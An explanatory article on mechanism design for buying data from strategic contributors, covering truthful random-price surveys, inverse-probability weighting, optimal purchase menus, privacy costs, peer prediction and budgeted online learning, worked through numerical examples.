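# Acquiring data from strategic contributors for mean estimation and online learning

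## Why data from paid contributors differs from ordinary data

Acquiring data from strategic contributors is a problem that spans statistics, machine learning and economics. A buyer, such as a health agency, a drug company or a firm that needs labels for its images, wants to estimate some quantity or train a predictor. The contributors, who hold the data or would have to produce it, expect payment or something else in return, and they decide whether to take part, how careful to be and what to hand over. Researchers study which rules for buying and paying still give the buyer an accurate result when contributors make those decisions in their own interest.

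Textbook statistics ignores people's decisions about whether to provide data. A surveyor picks people at random, asks each a yes-or-no question and uses the share of yeses as the estimate. Getting within α of the true share takes on the order of 1/α² people, or roughly ten thousand for one percentage point. *Conducting Truthful Surveys, Cheaply* (Roth and Schoenebeck, 2012) starts from the problem that a surveyor can pick people at random but cannot make them answer. *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation* (Chen, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a public health administration that wants to know the average weight of a population. Weight is sensitive, and the people who agree to be weighed are probably lighter and healthier than those who refuse.

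### Bias, variance and error

The mean is the average over the whole population. For a yes-or-no question, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, it is the share who would say yes. An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into a guess at the mean. Another sample would have led to another guess, so statisticians judge the rule by how its guesses behave over all the samples that might have come up. Bias is the gap between the average guess and the truth. Variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average. The mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, combines the two:

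mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a buyer averages n independent readings, each centred on the truth with variance σ². The bias is zero and the mean squared error is σ²/n, which *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) uses as the baseline for a person who collects data alone. Four times as many readings halve the typical error. Bias does not depend on n, so a buyer whose sample leaves out a certain kind of person cannot reduce the resulting bias by buying more data sampled the same way.

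### Learning one round at a time

In online learning, data points arrive one at a time, and the learner must make a choice before seeing each one. In round t, the learner announces a choice h_t, such as a predicted number. The learner then sees a loss function f_t, which gives the loss for every possible choice in that round, and incurs the loss f_t(h_t). In the textbook *Online Learning*, Orabona (2019) uses worst-case assumptions, under which the data need not come from any fixed distribution and an adversary may even have chosen them.

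Without a distribution there is no true mean to aim at, so the score has to be relative. Regret is the learner's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight:

Regret = Σ f_t(h_t) − min over h of Σ f_t(h)

A forecaster predicts whether each of thirty days will be wet or dry and gets 11 wrong. Predicting "dry" every day would have been wrong 9 times, and "wet" 21 times, so the forecaster's regret is 11 − 9 = 2. Standard algorithms keep regret over T rounds to the order of √T, so regret per round falls towards zero as T grows. Mean estimation is closely related to this problem. When the loss is the squared distance between the guess and the number that arrives, the best fixed guess in hindsight is the mean of all the numbers.

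Paying for data changes the learning problem in two ways. First, *Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement* (Abernethy, Chen and colleagues, 2015) studies a version in which the learner bears the loss of every round whether or not it bought that round's data, so it cannot improve its score by ignoring expensive contributors. Second, a budget links the rounds. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls the classical problem stateless, meaning that a choice affects only the payoff of its own round. With a budget, a learner that spends freely in the first hundred rounds has less left for the rest.

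### Mechanisms and equilibrium

A mechanism is the set of rules that the buyer announces beforehand: whose data to buy, what to pay and how to use the data. Roth and Schoenebeck describe a survey mechanism with two functions. Each contributor has a private cost c, the least payment for which he or she would supply the data, and reports some cost ĉ, which may be a lie. The buyer then purchases the data with probability A(ĉ) and pays P(ĉ) for it; otherwise the two part with no payment. The contributor's expected gain is

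A(ĉ) × (P(ĉ) − c)

The mechanism is truthful if a contributor maximizes this gain by reporting their real cost, whatever that cost is. It is individually rational if no contributor expects to lose by taking part.

Paying people whatever cost they report is individually rational but not truthful. For costs of 1 or more, Roth and Schoenebeck give an example that is both individually rational and truthful, in which the buyer buys with probability 1/ĉ² and pays 2ĉ, where ĉ is the reported cost. Someone who truthfully reports a cost of 2 sells with probability 1/4 and gains 4 − 2 from a sale, or 0.50 on average. Claiming a cost of 3 raises the payment to 6 but cuts the chance of a sale to 1/9, so the average gain drops to 0.44. Claiming 1.5 also gives 0.44. A posted price, or take-it-or-leave-it offer, is a simpler way to get both properties. People accept if the offer covers their cost, and their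 claims about the cost can't change the offer.

In these examples a contributor can ignore everyone else. When a payment depends on what other people report, they no longer can, and the designer looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per contributor, from which no contributor gains by deviating alone. An equilibrium gives a weaker assurance than a dominant strategy, which is best whatever the others do. A mechanism can also have several equilibria, some of which may be useless to the buyer. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that under some earlier payment schemes, workers could all rate every item "good" without looking at it, and that this could be an equilibrium that paid more than honest rating.

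### Private cost, hidden effort and false reports

A buyer may be unable to see three things about a contributor, and they do different kinds of damage.

Contributors' private costs determine who takes part. If those costs are correlated with the data, as with body weight, the people who sell differ from those who do not, and the estimate is biased. The field's two founding papers, by Roth and Schoenebeck on estimating a mean and by Abernethy and colleagues on online learning, model this problem and leave the other two aside. In both papers, contributors already have their data and cannot fake it. They may misreport their costs, but their only real choice is whether to sell.

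The assumption that contributors do not falsify their data is reasonable when the buyer can check the data. Abernethy and colleagues imagine a hospital that acts as broker between a drug company and its patients and vouches for the records. Chen, Immorlica and colleagues use the example of a scale in a public place. The assumption is harder to accept for a questionnaire about drinking or debt, where the people with the highest cost of revealing an answer often have the most reason to give a false one. It is therefore weakest in some of the cases that motivate the theory.

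Paid contributors affect how noisy their data is by choosing how much effort to make. In *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2015) model workers whose effort lowers the variance of a reading. The buyer sees the reading but not the effort. The readings are unbiased at any level of effort, but the worker's effort determines σ² in σ²/n, the variance of the sample mean, and a flat fee per reading gives the worker no reason to keep σ² small.

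Noise can vary between contributors even when no effort is hidden. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) studies sellers whose data quality is fixed and known only to themselves, so the buyer has to find a good seller rather than make a worker try harder. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026) studies a similar market in which sellers can give away some data as evidence of quality. In *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates With Strategic Data Sources* (Roussillon, Gast and colleagues, 2021), contributors do choose their precision, but they disclose it. The problem there is free-riding, because everyone benefits from the shared estimate but would rather others supplied the precise data.

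The contributors in *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) may collect too little data, to save money, or misreport what they collected, to earn more. Checking only the size of a dataset does not help much, because contributors can invent data. Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy describe a contributor who collects a few readings, fits a normal distribution to them and draws the rest from it. If 10 readings are real and 90 are invented this way, a buyer who assumes all 100 are real expects a mean squared error of σ²/100. The actual error is a little over σ²/10, because the invented readings add no information about the true mean.

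A paid contributor may neither make an effort nor report honestly. For example, a worker on a crowdsourcing site, where a requester offers small tasks to many strangers, may declare every image clean without opening any. Dasgupta and Ghosh contrast this worker with someone who has bought a product and already has an opinion of it, and who only needs a reason to report that opinion honestly. The worker first needs a reason to form one. The requester usually has no true answers to check against, so researchers in this area use peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports compare with other people's. In *Sequential Peer Prediction*, Liu and Chen (2017) distinguish their problem from those of the two founding papers because the requester observes neither the effort nor the true answer and also has to learn how large a bonus to offer.

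### What a flat price does

Private costs alone can make a survey inaccurate, even when everyone is careful and honest. As Chen and Zheng (2018) explain in *Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation*, a fixed payment below some people's costs biases the sample towards people with low costs, while a payment above everyone's cost uses up the budget on a small sample.

In an example from Chen, Immorlica and colleagues, half of a population has a cost of 0 dollars, a quarter has a cost of 4 and a quarter has a cost of 8, and the buyer can spend 7 dollars per person. Suppose also that the buyer asks a yes-or-no question, and that 10% of the cheapest group, 50% of the middle group and 90% of the most expensive group would answer yes. Among 1,000 people, that makes 50 + 125 + 225 = 400 yeses, so the true mean is 0.40.

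The buyer offers everyone 4 dollars. The first two groups, 750 people, accept, and 175 of them answer yes. The estimate is 175/750, or about 23%, and the buyer has spent 3,000 of the 7,000 dollars available. The buyer knows from the refusals that a quarter of the population is missing. The true share could be anywhere from 17.5%, if all 250 missing people would have answered no, to 42.5%, if they would all have answered yes. The purchased data can't narrow that range, because nobody in the sample resembles the people outside it.

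Offering 8 dollars removes the bias, since everyone accepts, but it costs 8,000 dollars. The buyer faces this tradeoff only because people's costs are private. A buyer who knew them could pay each person their exact cost and collect all 1,000 answers for 3,000 dollars, the same amount that bought a biased sample of 750 at the flat price of 4 dollars. Asking people for their costs and paying what they report does not solve the problem, because everyone would report 8 dollars.

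The buyer can stay within the budget without bias by offering 8 dollars to 875 people picked at random and leaving out the other 125, which only reduces precision. But an unbiased flat price has to meet the highest cost in the population, which is infeasible if even a few people would want a million dollars. Roth and Schoenebeck avoid this problem by drawing prices at random and giving more weight to answers the buyer was less likely to obtain.

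How much the bias matters depends on the size of the purchase. Suppose the population is very large, with the same proportions, and the buyer spends 4,000 dollars. A thousand answers at 4 dollars have a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of about 0.17, nearly all of it bias. Five hundred answers at 8 dollars have a typical error of about 0.02. But if the buyer spends less than roughly 43 dollars, the cheaper, biased sample has the smaller error, because with only five or ten answers, doubling the sample reduces variance by more than the bias adds to the mean squared error. Eliminating bias is therefore not always the first priority, and Chen and Zheng later accept some bias in exchange for a shorter confidence interval.

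An online learner that offered 4 dollars in every round would have a similar problem. With squared loss, it would settle near 0.23 while the best fixed guess was 0.40, and its loss would stay about 0.028 per round higher than that guess's. Its regret would therefore grow in proportion to T, whereas a learner with free data can keep regret on the order of √T.

The main cases differ as follows in what stays out of the buyer's sight and in what the buyer is after.

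| Case | What the buyer cannot see | What the buyer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Roth and Schoenebeck; Chen, Immorlica and colleagues | Each person's cost, though the buyer knows how costs are distributed | An unbiased mean with low variance, within a budget |
| Chen and Zheng | Each person's cost and the distribution of costs | An unbiased mean or a short confidence interval, within a budget |
| Abernethy and colleagues | Each person's cost | Low regret, within a budget |
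| Cai and colleagues | Effort | The smallest weighted sum of error and payments |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Effort, honesty and the true answers | Full effort and honest answers |
| Liu and Chen | Effort, its cost to workers, honesty and the true answers | The bonus that best balances accuracy against payments |
| Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy | How much data each contributor collected, and whether it is real | Low error and low collection costs for the whole group |
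| Roussillon and colleagues | Neither cost nor effort is the obstacle: contributors disclose their precision | An accurate regression in spite of free-riding |

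## Paying for survey answers when the distribution of costs is known

In Roth and Schoenebeck's survey, the buyer draws a separate random price for each person instead of offering everyone the same one. High offers are rare, but everyone has some chance of getting an offer that covers their cost. Roth and Schoenebeck worked out how often the buyer should offer each price.

In this model, the buyer approaches n people picked at random, each with a yes-or-no answer q (1 or 0) and a private cost c. The buyer knows how costs are distributed. F(c) is the share of people whose cost is c or less, and f(c) is the density, which is higher where more people have costs close to c. The buyer doesn't know how costs and answers are related, so the method has to work even if everyone with a high cost would say yes, or if they would all say no. As before, people may lie about their costs but not about their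 answers.

### Why random prices are enough

A survey mechanism could in principle use any purchase probability A(c) and any payment P(c). Truthfulness narrows the choice a great deal. Take two people with costs x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is higher. In a truthful survey, neither of them can gain by reporting the other's cost. Writing out those two conditions and adding them makes the payments cancel, which leaves

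(x₂ − x₁) × (A(x₁) − A(x₂)) ≥ 0

In a truthful survey, the probability A(c) of buying an answer from someone with cost c can never rise with c. A random price produces the same pattern, because it is less likely to cover a higher cost. The buyer can therefore reproduce any truthful survey by drawing a random price that is at least c with probability A(c), and buying whenever the price covers the reported cost. Roth and Schoenebeck prove that the average payment is also the same.

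In their earlier example, when someone's cost is c, the buyer buys with probability 1/c² and pays 2c. The equivalent random price is at least x with probability 1/x². Someone with a cost of 2 gets an offer of at least 2 a quarter of the time, and those offers average 4, the amount the original survey would have paid.

People report their costs honestly because, as with any posted price, their report cannot change the price they are offered. Overstating their cost risks missing a profitable sale, and understating it risks selling at a loss.

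### Weighting the answers

Even with random prices, people with low costs sell more often, which biases the sample. The buyer corrects for this with inverse-probability weighting, also called the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. The buyer multiplies each purchased answer by 1/A(c), where A(c) is the probability that a person with cost c sells. People who did not sell count as zero, and the buyer divides the total by n, the number of people approached.

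Someone with answer q who sells with probability 1/4 contributes 4q a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, which averages to q. This holds for each person separately, so the estimate is unbiased no matter how costs and answers are related. Roth and Schoenebeck use this estimator throughout because it is the only unbiased one that adds up the answers with weights based on cost.

In the earlier example, 1,000 people have costs of 0, 4 or 8 dollars, and the three groups contain 50, 125 and 225 yeses. For each person, the buyer tosses a coin to decide whether to offer 4 or 8 dollars. The first two groups always sell, which gives 50 + 125 yeses. The most expensive group sells half the time, which gives about 112 yeses, and the buyer counts each of these twice. The total averages 400, so the estimate is on average equal to the true share of 0.40. The survey costs about 5,500 dollars, compared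 with 8,000 for offering everyone 8.

The method fails if anyone's purchase probability is zero, because no weight can make up for people who never sell. Some of the prices must therefore reach the highest cost in the population.

### What the survey costs and how precise it is

People accept a price x if their cost is x or less, so a share F(x) of them accept it. If g(x) is the density of the random price, the expected total payment is

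n ∫ x F(x) g(x) dx

Integration by parts turns this into a formula in terms of the purchase probability:

n ∫ A(c) × (c + F(c)/f(c)) × f(c) dc

Chen, Immorlica and colleagues call the middle term, c + F(c)/f(c), the virtual cost. To buy more often from people with cost c, the buyer has to offer about c more often, and people with lower costs receive those higher offers too. The fraction F(c)/f(c) is the extra expense of paying them more, per additional person who sells. It is large where few people have a cost near c and many have a lower one.

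As for precision, a person with cost c contributes q/A(c) with probability A(c), and zero otherwise. The average square of that contribution is q/A(c), which is at most 1/A(c). The variance is the average square minus the square of the mean, so the variance of the whole estimate is at most

(1/n) ∫ f(c)/A(c) dc

This bound holds for every possible relation between costs and answers, and it exceeds the true worst-case variance by at most 1/n. Roth and Schoenebeck minimized the bound because it is easier to handle. Chen, Immorlica and colleagues later minimized the worst-case variance itself.

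### The best purchase probabilities

The buyer wants to make the bound as small as possible within a budget. Raising A(c) lowers the variance term f/A but adds to the payments in proportion to the virtual cost. The two effects balance when 1/A² is proportional to the virtual cost, which gives Roth and Schoenebeck's rule:

A(c) = √(α f(c) / (F(c) + c f(c))), capped at 1

This equals √(α / virtual cost). If one person's virtual cost is four times another's, the buyer buys from the first person half as often.

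A larger scaling constant α raises all the purchase probabilities that are still below 1, so the survey costs more and the variance bound falls. Exactly one value of α uses up a given budget. If the buyer instead fixes the variance and minimizes the cost, or minimizes some other combination of the two, the rule has the same form with a different α.

The formula sometimes gives a higher purchase probability to people with higher costs, which no truthful survey can do. This happens where the density of costs rises steeply, specifically where F f′ > 2f², with f′ the slope of the density. Suppose half of a population has costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, 48% has costs between 7 and 8, and the remaining 2% is spread over the gap. At a cost of 4, the virtual cost is about 157, because raising the offer there attracts very few new sellers but also raises the payment to everyone with a cost below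 1. At 7.5, the virtual cost is about 9. The buyer would therefore buy about four times as often at 7.5 as at 4, so people with a cost of 4 would claim 7.5.

Roth and Schoenebeck fix the rule by keeping the purchase probability constant over an interval that starts somewhat below the problem range and contains all of it. The buyer therefore never draws a price from inside that interval.

### An example with uniform costs

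Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then F(c) = c and f(c) = 1, so the virtual cost is 2c. With α = 1/8, the rule becomes

A(c) = min(1, √(c₀/c)), where c₀ = 1/16

People with costs up to 1/16 always sell, and those with a cost of 1 sell a quarter of the time. The buyer achieves this by offering a price of 1 to a random quarter of the people and a random price between 1/16 and 1 to everyone else, with low prices more likely than high ones.

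The expected payment per person is the integral of A(c) × 2c, which is about 0.332. The integral of 1/A(c) is about 2.69, so the variance bound is 2.69/n. The buyer could spend the same amount by offering a price of 1 to a random 33.2% of the people. Everyone who gets the offer would accept, and the bound would be 1/(0.332n), or about 3.01/n. Out of 1,000 people, the buyer gets about 437 answers with random prices and 332 with the flat price. But the extra answers come mostly from people with low costs, so the variance bound is only about 11% lower with random prices.

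The comparison looks like this for other budgets:

| α | Expected payment per person | Bound with random prices | Bound with a flat price of 1, same spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 0.167 | 5.34/n | 6.00/n |
| 1/8 | 0.332 | 2.69/n | 3.01/n |
| 1/2 | 0.646 | 1.42/n | 1.55/n |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.00/n | 1.00/n |

With uniform costs, the reduction never exceeds one ninth, but it can be far larger when a few people have very high costs. Suppose 99% of people have a cost of 1 dollar and 1% have a cost of 100 dollars. If the buyer offers 100 dollars to a random 1% of people and 1 dollar to the rest, the buyer spends about 1.98 dollars per person and gets a bound of 1.99/n. Spending the same amount on flat offers of 100 dollars would reach only about 2% of people and give a bound of about 50/n.

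In that example, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten of the expensive people, and in nine surveys out of ten the buyer gets no answer from any of them. In most of the remaining surveys, the buyer gets one answer from this group and counts it as a hundred. The estimate is unbiased because these errors cancel over many surveys, but a buyer who runs only one might prefer to ignore the expensive 1% and accept a bias of at most one percentage point. Roth and Schoenebeck leave open the question of when a biased estimate would be more accurate overall.

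How the buyer codes the answers can matter more than which prices it offers. In the uniform example with α = 1/8, the true worst-case variance of the weighted estimate is about 1.79/n. Offering everyone a flat price of 1 and averaging the answers would do better, with a variance of at most 0.75/n. The weighted estimate does badly because a yes counts 1/A(c) while a no counts the same as not selling. Roth and Schoenebeck mention fixing this by coding yes as −1 and no as +1. When the buyer converts the result back into a share of yeses, the worst-case variance is 0.67/n, a quarter of the bound of 2.69/n. With 1,000 people, that is a typical error of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the flat price.

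Approaching more people on the same budget does not help much either. Doubling n would lower the bound in this example by less than half a percent, because the buyer would have to buy about half as often from almost everyone. If each approach costs something even when the person refuses, there is a single best number of people to approach.

### What happens if the assumptions fail

The buyer needs F to choose good prices, but the estimate stays unbiased if F is somewhat wrong, because the weights depend only on the purchase probabilities, which the buyer sets. A mistake about F mainly affects the budget. If the buyer in the uniform example expects costs between 0 and 1 but they lie between 0 and 1/2, the survey costs about 0.38 per person instead of 0.332. Underestimating the highest cost is more serious. If 5% of people have costs above 1, those people never sell, and the estimate can be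 off by up to five percentage points. Chen and Zheng later addressed the case where the buyer does not know F at all.

The buyer also needs to know each seller's cost, because the weight depends on it. Accepting an offer of 0.80 reveals only that a seller's cost is at most 0.80, so sellers have to state their lowest acceptable price before the buyer draws the actual one. Economists use the same procedure in experiments, where it is called the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, and people often do not respond to it as the theory predicts. Cason and Plott, in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, used it to measure the value of a card that people could exchange for 2 dollars in cash. The measured value was not 2 dollars, which they attribute to mistakes by some participants. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced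 subjects*, broadly replicated the result. The proposed explanation is that many people confuse the procedure with an auction that pays them the price they name.

A seller who makes that mistake would ask for more than their real cost. This usually does not bias the estimate. The person sells less often, but the buyer uses the same inflated number to calculate the weight, so the average contribution is still q. The exception is a report above the highest price on offer. If everyone in the uniform example overstated their cost by 20%, the sixth of the population with costs above 0.83 would never sell. The buyer could prevent this by treating every report above 1 as a report of 1. If people understate their costs instead, they may back out when they see a price below their real cost.

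In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) found a large nonresponse bias in a survey about work during the COVID-19 pandemic, which offered people randomly assigned payments for taking part. They measured the bias by linking the survey to administrative records that also covered nonrespondents. A statistical model that used the random payments came closer to the truth than the other methods they tested. This model has two hidden traits that influence participation, whereas Roth and Schoenebeck's has only one, the cost. If some people would not respond at any price, random prices cannot make the estimate unbiased.

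The assumption that nobody lies about their answer is the hardest to do without. In the uniform example, suppose someone has a cost of 0.90 for revealing the truth but could give a false answer at no cost. This person gains about 0.03 on average by selling honestly, but about 0.44 by reporting a cost of zero and then lying.

### When the cost is a loss of privacy

Roth and Schoenebeck treat the cost of answering as a fixed number and do not model its source. If the cost comes from a concern for privacy, it should depend on how much the published result reveals. Ghosh and Roth (2010), in *Selling Privacy at Auction*, model this cost with differential privacy, a standard measure of privacy loss. A calculation is ε-differentially private for a person if changing that person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is roughly 1 + ε when ε is small. The buyer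 achieves this by adding random noise to the result. In the simplest version of the model, a person's cost is ε times a private number v.

In Ghosh and Roth's setting, an institution such as a hospital already holds the data, so people can lie about v but not about their answers. Ghosh and Roth prove that an accurate estimate requires some privacy loss from nearly everyone. In a population of 10,000, estimating the true share to within one percentage point with probability two thirds requires at least 9,600 people to each bear a loss of at least ε = 1/400. This is because if many people had less influence than this, half of them could change their answers and the published estimate would hardly change. Taking a small random sample does not avoid the problem, because anyone who might have been sampled also bears some loss.

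A second result concerns what people reveal by reporting their costs. Ghosh and Roth give the example of a woman who visits an oncologist and then asks for much more money for her data. Her new price reveals something even if she never sells. If people must also be compensated for this disclosure, and v can be arbitrarily high, then no mechanism that asks for their costs can be individually rational, make finite payments and produce a useful estimate. Limiting v to some range would avoid the impossibility, but people above the limit would stay out and the estimate would again be biased. The result does not apply to Roth and Schoenebeck's survey, which offers no privacy guarantee and does not compensate people for what their reported costs reveal.

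*Take it or Leave it* (Ligett and Roth, 2012) gets around the impossibility with a surveyor who stops people on the street. The surveyor offers one price to a batch of people, then a higher price to a new batch, and continues until nearly everyone in a batch accepts. The estimate uses only the last batch, so almost no answers are missing. The surveyor does not need to know F, and the total cost is not far above that of the best single price. But Ligett and Roth have to weaken individual rationality, because people cannot avoid being asked and those who refuse get no compensation for what their refusal reveals. The batches are also very large. For an accuracy of five percentage points, the first contains 40,000 people, although Ligett and Roth did not try to keep the numbers small.

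All of this work assumes the buyer can verify the answers. Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2014), in *Buying Private Data without Verification*, drop that assumption and use peer prediction instead. Each person reports yes or no, and the buyer adds noise to the total, then pays each person as if they had bet on the noisy share of yeses among the others. Someone whose true answer is yes has reason to expect more yeses from other people, so reporting yes is their better bet. The buyer never asks about costs and needs only a rough upper limit on them.

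In exchange, the buyer gives up several things:

- Honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. It is an equilibrium, so it pays only if nearly everyone else is honest too.
- The estimate is no longer unbiased, only close to the truth with high probability.
- The buyer must know beforehand how people's own answers affect what they expect of others. If everyone already agreed on the share of yeses, a person's own answer would tell them nothing new and the payments could not reward honesty.

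The second and third points are connected. Suppose that people whose answer is yes expect 30% of the others to say yes, and people whose answer is no expect 20%. The proof works only if the share of people who stay out or lie is below 5%, which is half the difference between the two expectations. People whose privacy costs exceed a threshold may stay out or lie, so the payments have to be high enough that more than 95% of the population has costs below that threshold.

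Under a stricter assumption about how privacy costs shrink as the noise grows, Ghosh and colleagues show that the total payment falls towards zero as the population grows, because each person has less influence on the result. *Truthful High Dimensional Sparse Linear Regression* (2024) uses the same kind of threshold equilibrium for regression with many variables. It does not guarantee individual rationality for everyone either, since some people's privacy costs may be too high for any payment to persuade them to report truthfully.

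## The exact best price menu, and surveys that learn costs as they go

Chen, Immorlica and colleagues minimized the worst-case variance exactly. Their purchase probabilities are much like those Roth and Schoenebeck derived from their upper bound, except at the bottom of the cost range. There the buyer may buy from everyone equally often, even when the budget is too small to buy from all of them every time.

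To see where the difference comes from, let π_t be the share of people with cost c_t, A_t the probability of buying from them, and q_t the share of them who would answer yes. The variance of the weighted estimate satisfies

n × variance = Σ π_t q_t / A_t − (Σ π_t q_t)²

Roth and Schoenebeck's bound leaves out the second term, the square of the true mean. Without that term, the worst case is always a population in which everyone says yes, where the true mean is 1 and the omitted term is largest. When the term is included, the worst case is often a mixture of yeses and noes, which can require different prices.

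### The menu in the running example

The running example has costs of 0, 4 and 8 dollars, for a half, a quarter and a quarter of the population, and a budget of 7 dollars per person. When costs take only a few values, the virtual cost becomes

c_t + (c_t − c_{t−1}) × (share of people with lower costs) / (share of people with cost c_t)

For each person with a cost of 8 dollars, there are three people with lower costs. Each extra purchase at 8 dollars raises the payments to those three by 4 dollars each, or 12 dollars in total, so the virtual cost is 8 + 12 = 20 dollars. By the same calculation, the virtual cost is 12 dollars for people with a cost of 4, and 0 for people with a cost of 0.

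The buyer can plan as if they knew everyone's virtual cost and paid exactly that amount. The only other requirement is that the purchase probability never rises with cost. Chen, Immorlica and colleagues assume that virtual costs rise with real costs, which ensures that the best plan meets this requirement.

The best plan for the running example is a menu with two options. A contributor can sell for certain at 7.20 dollars, or take a 4/5 chance of selling at 8 dollars.

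| Cost | Gain from selling for certain at 7.20 | Average gain from a 4/5 chance of selling at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.20 | 6.40 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 8 | −0.80 | 0 |

People with a cost of 0 choose the first option and people with a cost of 8 choose the second. People with a cost of 4 are indifferent, because 7.20 is the lowest price that keeps them from preferring the second option. The theory assumes they choose the first. A buyer who doubts this could raise the first price by a cent, which would cost an extra 7.50 dollars per thousand people. Even if some people chose the other option, the estimate would stay unbiased, because the buyer weights each person's answer by the probability attached to the option they chose.

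With 1,000 people, the buyer pays 750 × 7.20 = 5,400 dollars to the first two groups and, on average, 200 × 8 = 1,600 dollars to the third. That uses the full 7,000-dollar budget. The first two groups supply 50 + 125 = 175 yeses. The buyer gets about 180 of the 225 yeses in the third group and counts each as 1.25, which brings the total back to 400 and the estimate to 0.40.

The menu is also equivalent to a random price. If the buyer offers each person 8 dollars with probability 4/5 and 4 dollars otherwise, people with costs of 0 or 4 dollars always sell and receive 7.20 dollars on average.

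### An opponent who chooses the data

Chen, Immorlica and colleagues found the best menu by treating the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The buyer chooses the purchase probabilities within the budget, and an opponent chooses the share of yeses in each cost group to make the variance as large as possible. In an equilibrium of this game, the buyer's choice has the lowest worst-case variance.

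Each side has a simple best response. For the opponent, turning a no into a yes raises the first term of the variance in proportion to 1/A_t, but it also raises the mean, which the formula squares and subtracts. The opponent therefore makes everyone say yes in groups where 1/A_t is more than twice the mean, and everyone say no in groups where it is less. If 1/A_t equals twice the mean, any share of yeses is equally good.

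The buyer's best response is to set A_t proportional to √(q_t / virtual cost), capped at 1. The buyer does better by buying more often from groups with many yeses, because a no counts as zero whether or not the buyer obtains it.

In equilibrium, everyone with a high cost says yes, so the buyer's formula reduces to one over the square root of the virtual cost. Among people with low costs, the opponent makes the share of yeses rise in proportion to the virtual cost. The two then cancel in the buyer's formula, so the buyer buys from all of these people equally often. Chen, Immorlica and colleagues call this pooling. The full solution is

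- A(c) = Ā, a constant, for costs up to some threshold
- A(c) = α / √(virtual cost) above the threshold

Suppose half of a population has a cost of 4 dollars and half has a cost of 5, and the buyer can spend 4 dollars per person. The virtual costs are 4 and 6. Roth and Schoenebeck's rule would buy from the cheaper half about 90% of the time and from the other half about 73% of the time. The exact solution buys from both halves 80% of the time, which the buyer can do by offering 5 dollars to a random 80% of people. In equilibrium, the opponent has half of the cheaper group and three quarters of the other group say yes. The share saying yes divided by the virtual cost is then the same for both groups (0.5/4 = 0.75/6), so the buyer has no reason to favour either. The worst-case variance is 0.391/n when the groups are pooled in this way and 0.434/n under Roth and Schoenebeck's rule.

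The buyer pools more people as the budget grows. With a very small budget there is no pooling, and Roth and Schoenebeck's rule is exactly right. Once the buyer can spend at least half of the highest virtual cost per person, the pooled group includes everyone, and the best mechanism offers a price equal to the highest cost to a random share of the population.

The solution also covers data that can take any value in a known range, such as body weight. The opponent then places each person at one end of the range or the other, so the guarantee is pessimistic for any real population. A buyer who wants to average several measurements, such as weight and blood pressure, taken from each person can use the same menu for all of them.

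### What the exact solution gains

In the running example, the exact solution is the same menu that Roth and Schoenebeck's rule gives with its cap at 1. Its worst-case variance is 0.3125/n, which occurs, for example, when everyone says yes except the people with a cost of 0. If the buyer instead offered 8 dollars to a random 7/8 of people and used the same kind of weighted estimate, the worst-case variance would be 0.3265/n. With 1,000 people, these variances correspond to typical errors of 1.77 and 1.81 percentage points.

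The gain is also small in the earlier example, where costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the budget is 0.332 per person. The exact rule buys only 56% of the time from people with costs up to about 0.21, and it buys slightly more often than the older rule from people with higher costs. This lowers the worst-case variance from 1.79/n to 1.75/n.

A buyer gains more by changing the estimator. In the running example, a buyer who offers 8 dollars to 875 of the 1,000 people and averages their answers has a worst-case variance of 0.286/n, lower than the optimal menu's 0.3125/n. The menu is optimal only for weighted estimates in which a "no" counts as zero.

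Coding yes and no as opposite numbers, as Roth and Schoenebeck do, lowers the menu's worst-case variance to 0.266/n, which beats the simple average. Every answer then has the same square, so the opponent no longer gains by placing the yeses in particular cost groups. Minimizing Roth and Schoenebeck's bound now minimizes the worst-case variance exactly, which makes their rule the best one. So for yes-or-no questions, pooling people whom the buyer does not always buy from is a response to counting noes as zero, and private costs alone do not require it.

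### Buying data for a regression

A health agency may want to know how the severity of a disease depends on age, height and gender, instead of its average severity. In a linear regression, the outcome is a weighted sum of features like these plus a residual, the part the features do not explain. Chen, Immorlica and colleagues let costs depend on the residual in any way, but assume costs are unrelated to the features. The buyer multiplies each person's squared error by 1/A(c) and fits the line that minimizes the sum.

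In a large sample, the error of the fitted coefficients is the product of two factors. One depends only on the features, and the other is the average of the squared residual divided by A(c). The menu affects only the second factor, so the buyer can choose the menu without knowing anything about the features.

The opponent must choose residuals that average zero. Suppose they can lie between −1 and 2. In the worst case, a third of people have a residual of 2 and everyone else has −1. The opponent assigns the residual of 2 to the third of people with the highest costs, since the buyer buys from them least often. Squared residuals are four times as large in that group, so for the same virtual cost, the buyer would like to buy from it twice as often as from everyone else.

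Near the boundary of that group, this would mean buying more often from people with slightly higher costs, which no truthful menu can do. The buyer instead uses a single purchase probability for a range of costs around the boundary. In a regression, the pooled group can therefore lie in the middle of the cost range. If the residuals can be equally large in both directions, pooling is unnecessary and Roth and Schoenebeck's formula applies again. The same results hold for nonlinear regression under a few additional technical conditions.

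The assumption that costs are unrelated to the features is strong. If sick people guard their records more closely and age predicts sickness, older people will have higher costs. The weights would still correct for the missing data in a large sample, but the menu would no longer be the best one.

### A survey that learns costs as it goes

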